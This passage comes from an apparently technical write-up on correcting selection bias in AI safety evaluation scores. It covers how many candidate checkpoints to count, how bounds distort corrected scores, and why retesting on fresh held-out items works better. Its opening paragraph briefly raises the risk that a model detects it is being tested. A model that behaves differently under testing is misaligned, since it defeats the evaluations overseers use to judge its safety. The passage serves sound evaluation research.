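Even a complete table would not show whether the judge misses harm or the model detects that it is being tested. The developer should therefore also report how well the judge agrees with human labels and, where possible, how the model's behaviour in tests compares with its behaviour in realistic conversations. The developer also needs to confirm that the tested and released versions are identical, including their instructions and safeguards.

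### Counting runs that stopped early

Developers abandon many training runs, and when they report N they have to decide which of these runs to include. An abandoned run should count if its results on the selection items influenced the decision to stop it.

A run that crashed, became too expensive or did badly on programming tests doesn't count if the developer stopped it before looking at any results on the selection items. The decision to stop it then didn't depend on luck on those items. Discarding such runs may change how safe the remaining candidates are, but it doesn't bias their scores.

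A run that the developer dropped because of a poor early safety score counts as a candidate. Suppose the developer tests 100 equally safe checkpoints on 100 items each, keeps the best 20, tests those on another 300 items and picks the highest total. The totals include the early results that got the 20 through, so the winner's score is about 2.6 points too high on average. An ordinary choice among 20 would make it 2.0 points too high, so a developer that reported only the 20 fully tested candidates would understate the bias.

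The right count is 100. If the developer had finished testing the other 80 as well, the winner would still be one of 100 candidates with complete scores, so the maximal inequality applies with N = 100 and gives a bound of 3.3 points. The developer could instead discard the early results and use only the later 300 items both to choose and to report. N would then be 20, but σ would rise to 1.26 points because there are fewer items, and the bound would be 3.1 points, only slightly better.

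Automatic testing during training can make N much larger than the number of runs. If 20 runs each produce 50 checkpoints, and the developer can pick any of them by its score on the selection items, N is 1,000 and the bound is 4.1 points. The developer can allow for the correlation between neighbouring checkpoints but should still count every one.

### Does a strict correction discourage testing?

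A partly valid objection to a correction that grows with N is that it penalises developers for testing more candidates, some of which might be safer. The table uses the pool in which true safety varies by one point around 95%, with 400 items per candidate, and again does not account for the slightly smaller noise of safer checkpoints.

| Candidates | Winner's average true safety | Average score after subtracting the bound | Average score after subtracting the exact normal average |
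|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 95.4% | 94.6% | 95.2% |
| 5 | 95.8% | 94.8% | 95.5% |
| 20 | 96.3% | 95.1% | 95.7% |
| 100 | 96.7% | 95.4% | 96.0% |

With the simple bound, a developer who tests two candidates instead of one gets a safer system but a lower corrected score, because the bound is loosest for small pools. The corrected score takes about 13 candidates to return to 95.0%. If the developer instead subtracts the exact average for independent normal noise, the corrected score rises with every additional candidate, though by less than true safety does.

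The corrected release rule can be even harsher. With a 96% bar and 400 items, doubling the pool from 20 to 40 candidates lowers the number of allowed failures from two to one. A checkpoint that is truly safe on 99% of items then has a 9% chance of staying within the limit, down from 24%. A developer who already has a promising checkpoint would have good reason not to test 20 more, or not to report having tested them.

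Retesting the chosen candidate on fresh items avoids most of these problems. The developer gets full credit for finding a safer candidate, and the required score is 98.4% whether there were 20 candidates or 40. If the 99% checkpoint is chosen, it would reach that score about 89% of the time. The developer also gains nothing by hiding candidates. It could still hide failed retests, unless an outside evaluator keeps the held-out items and runs the test.
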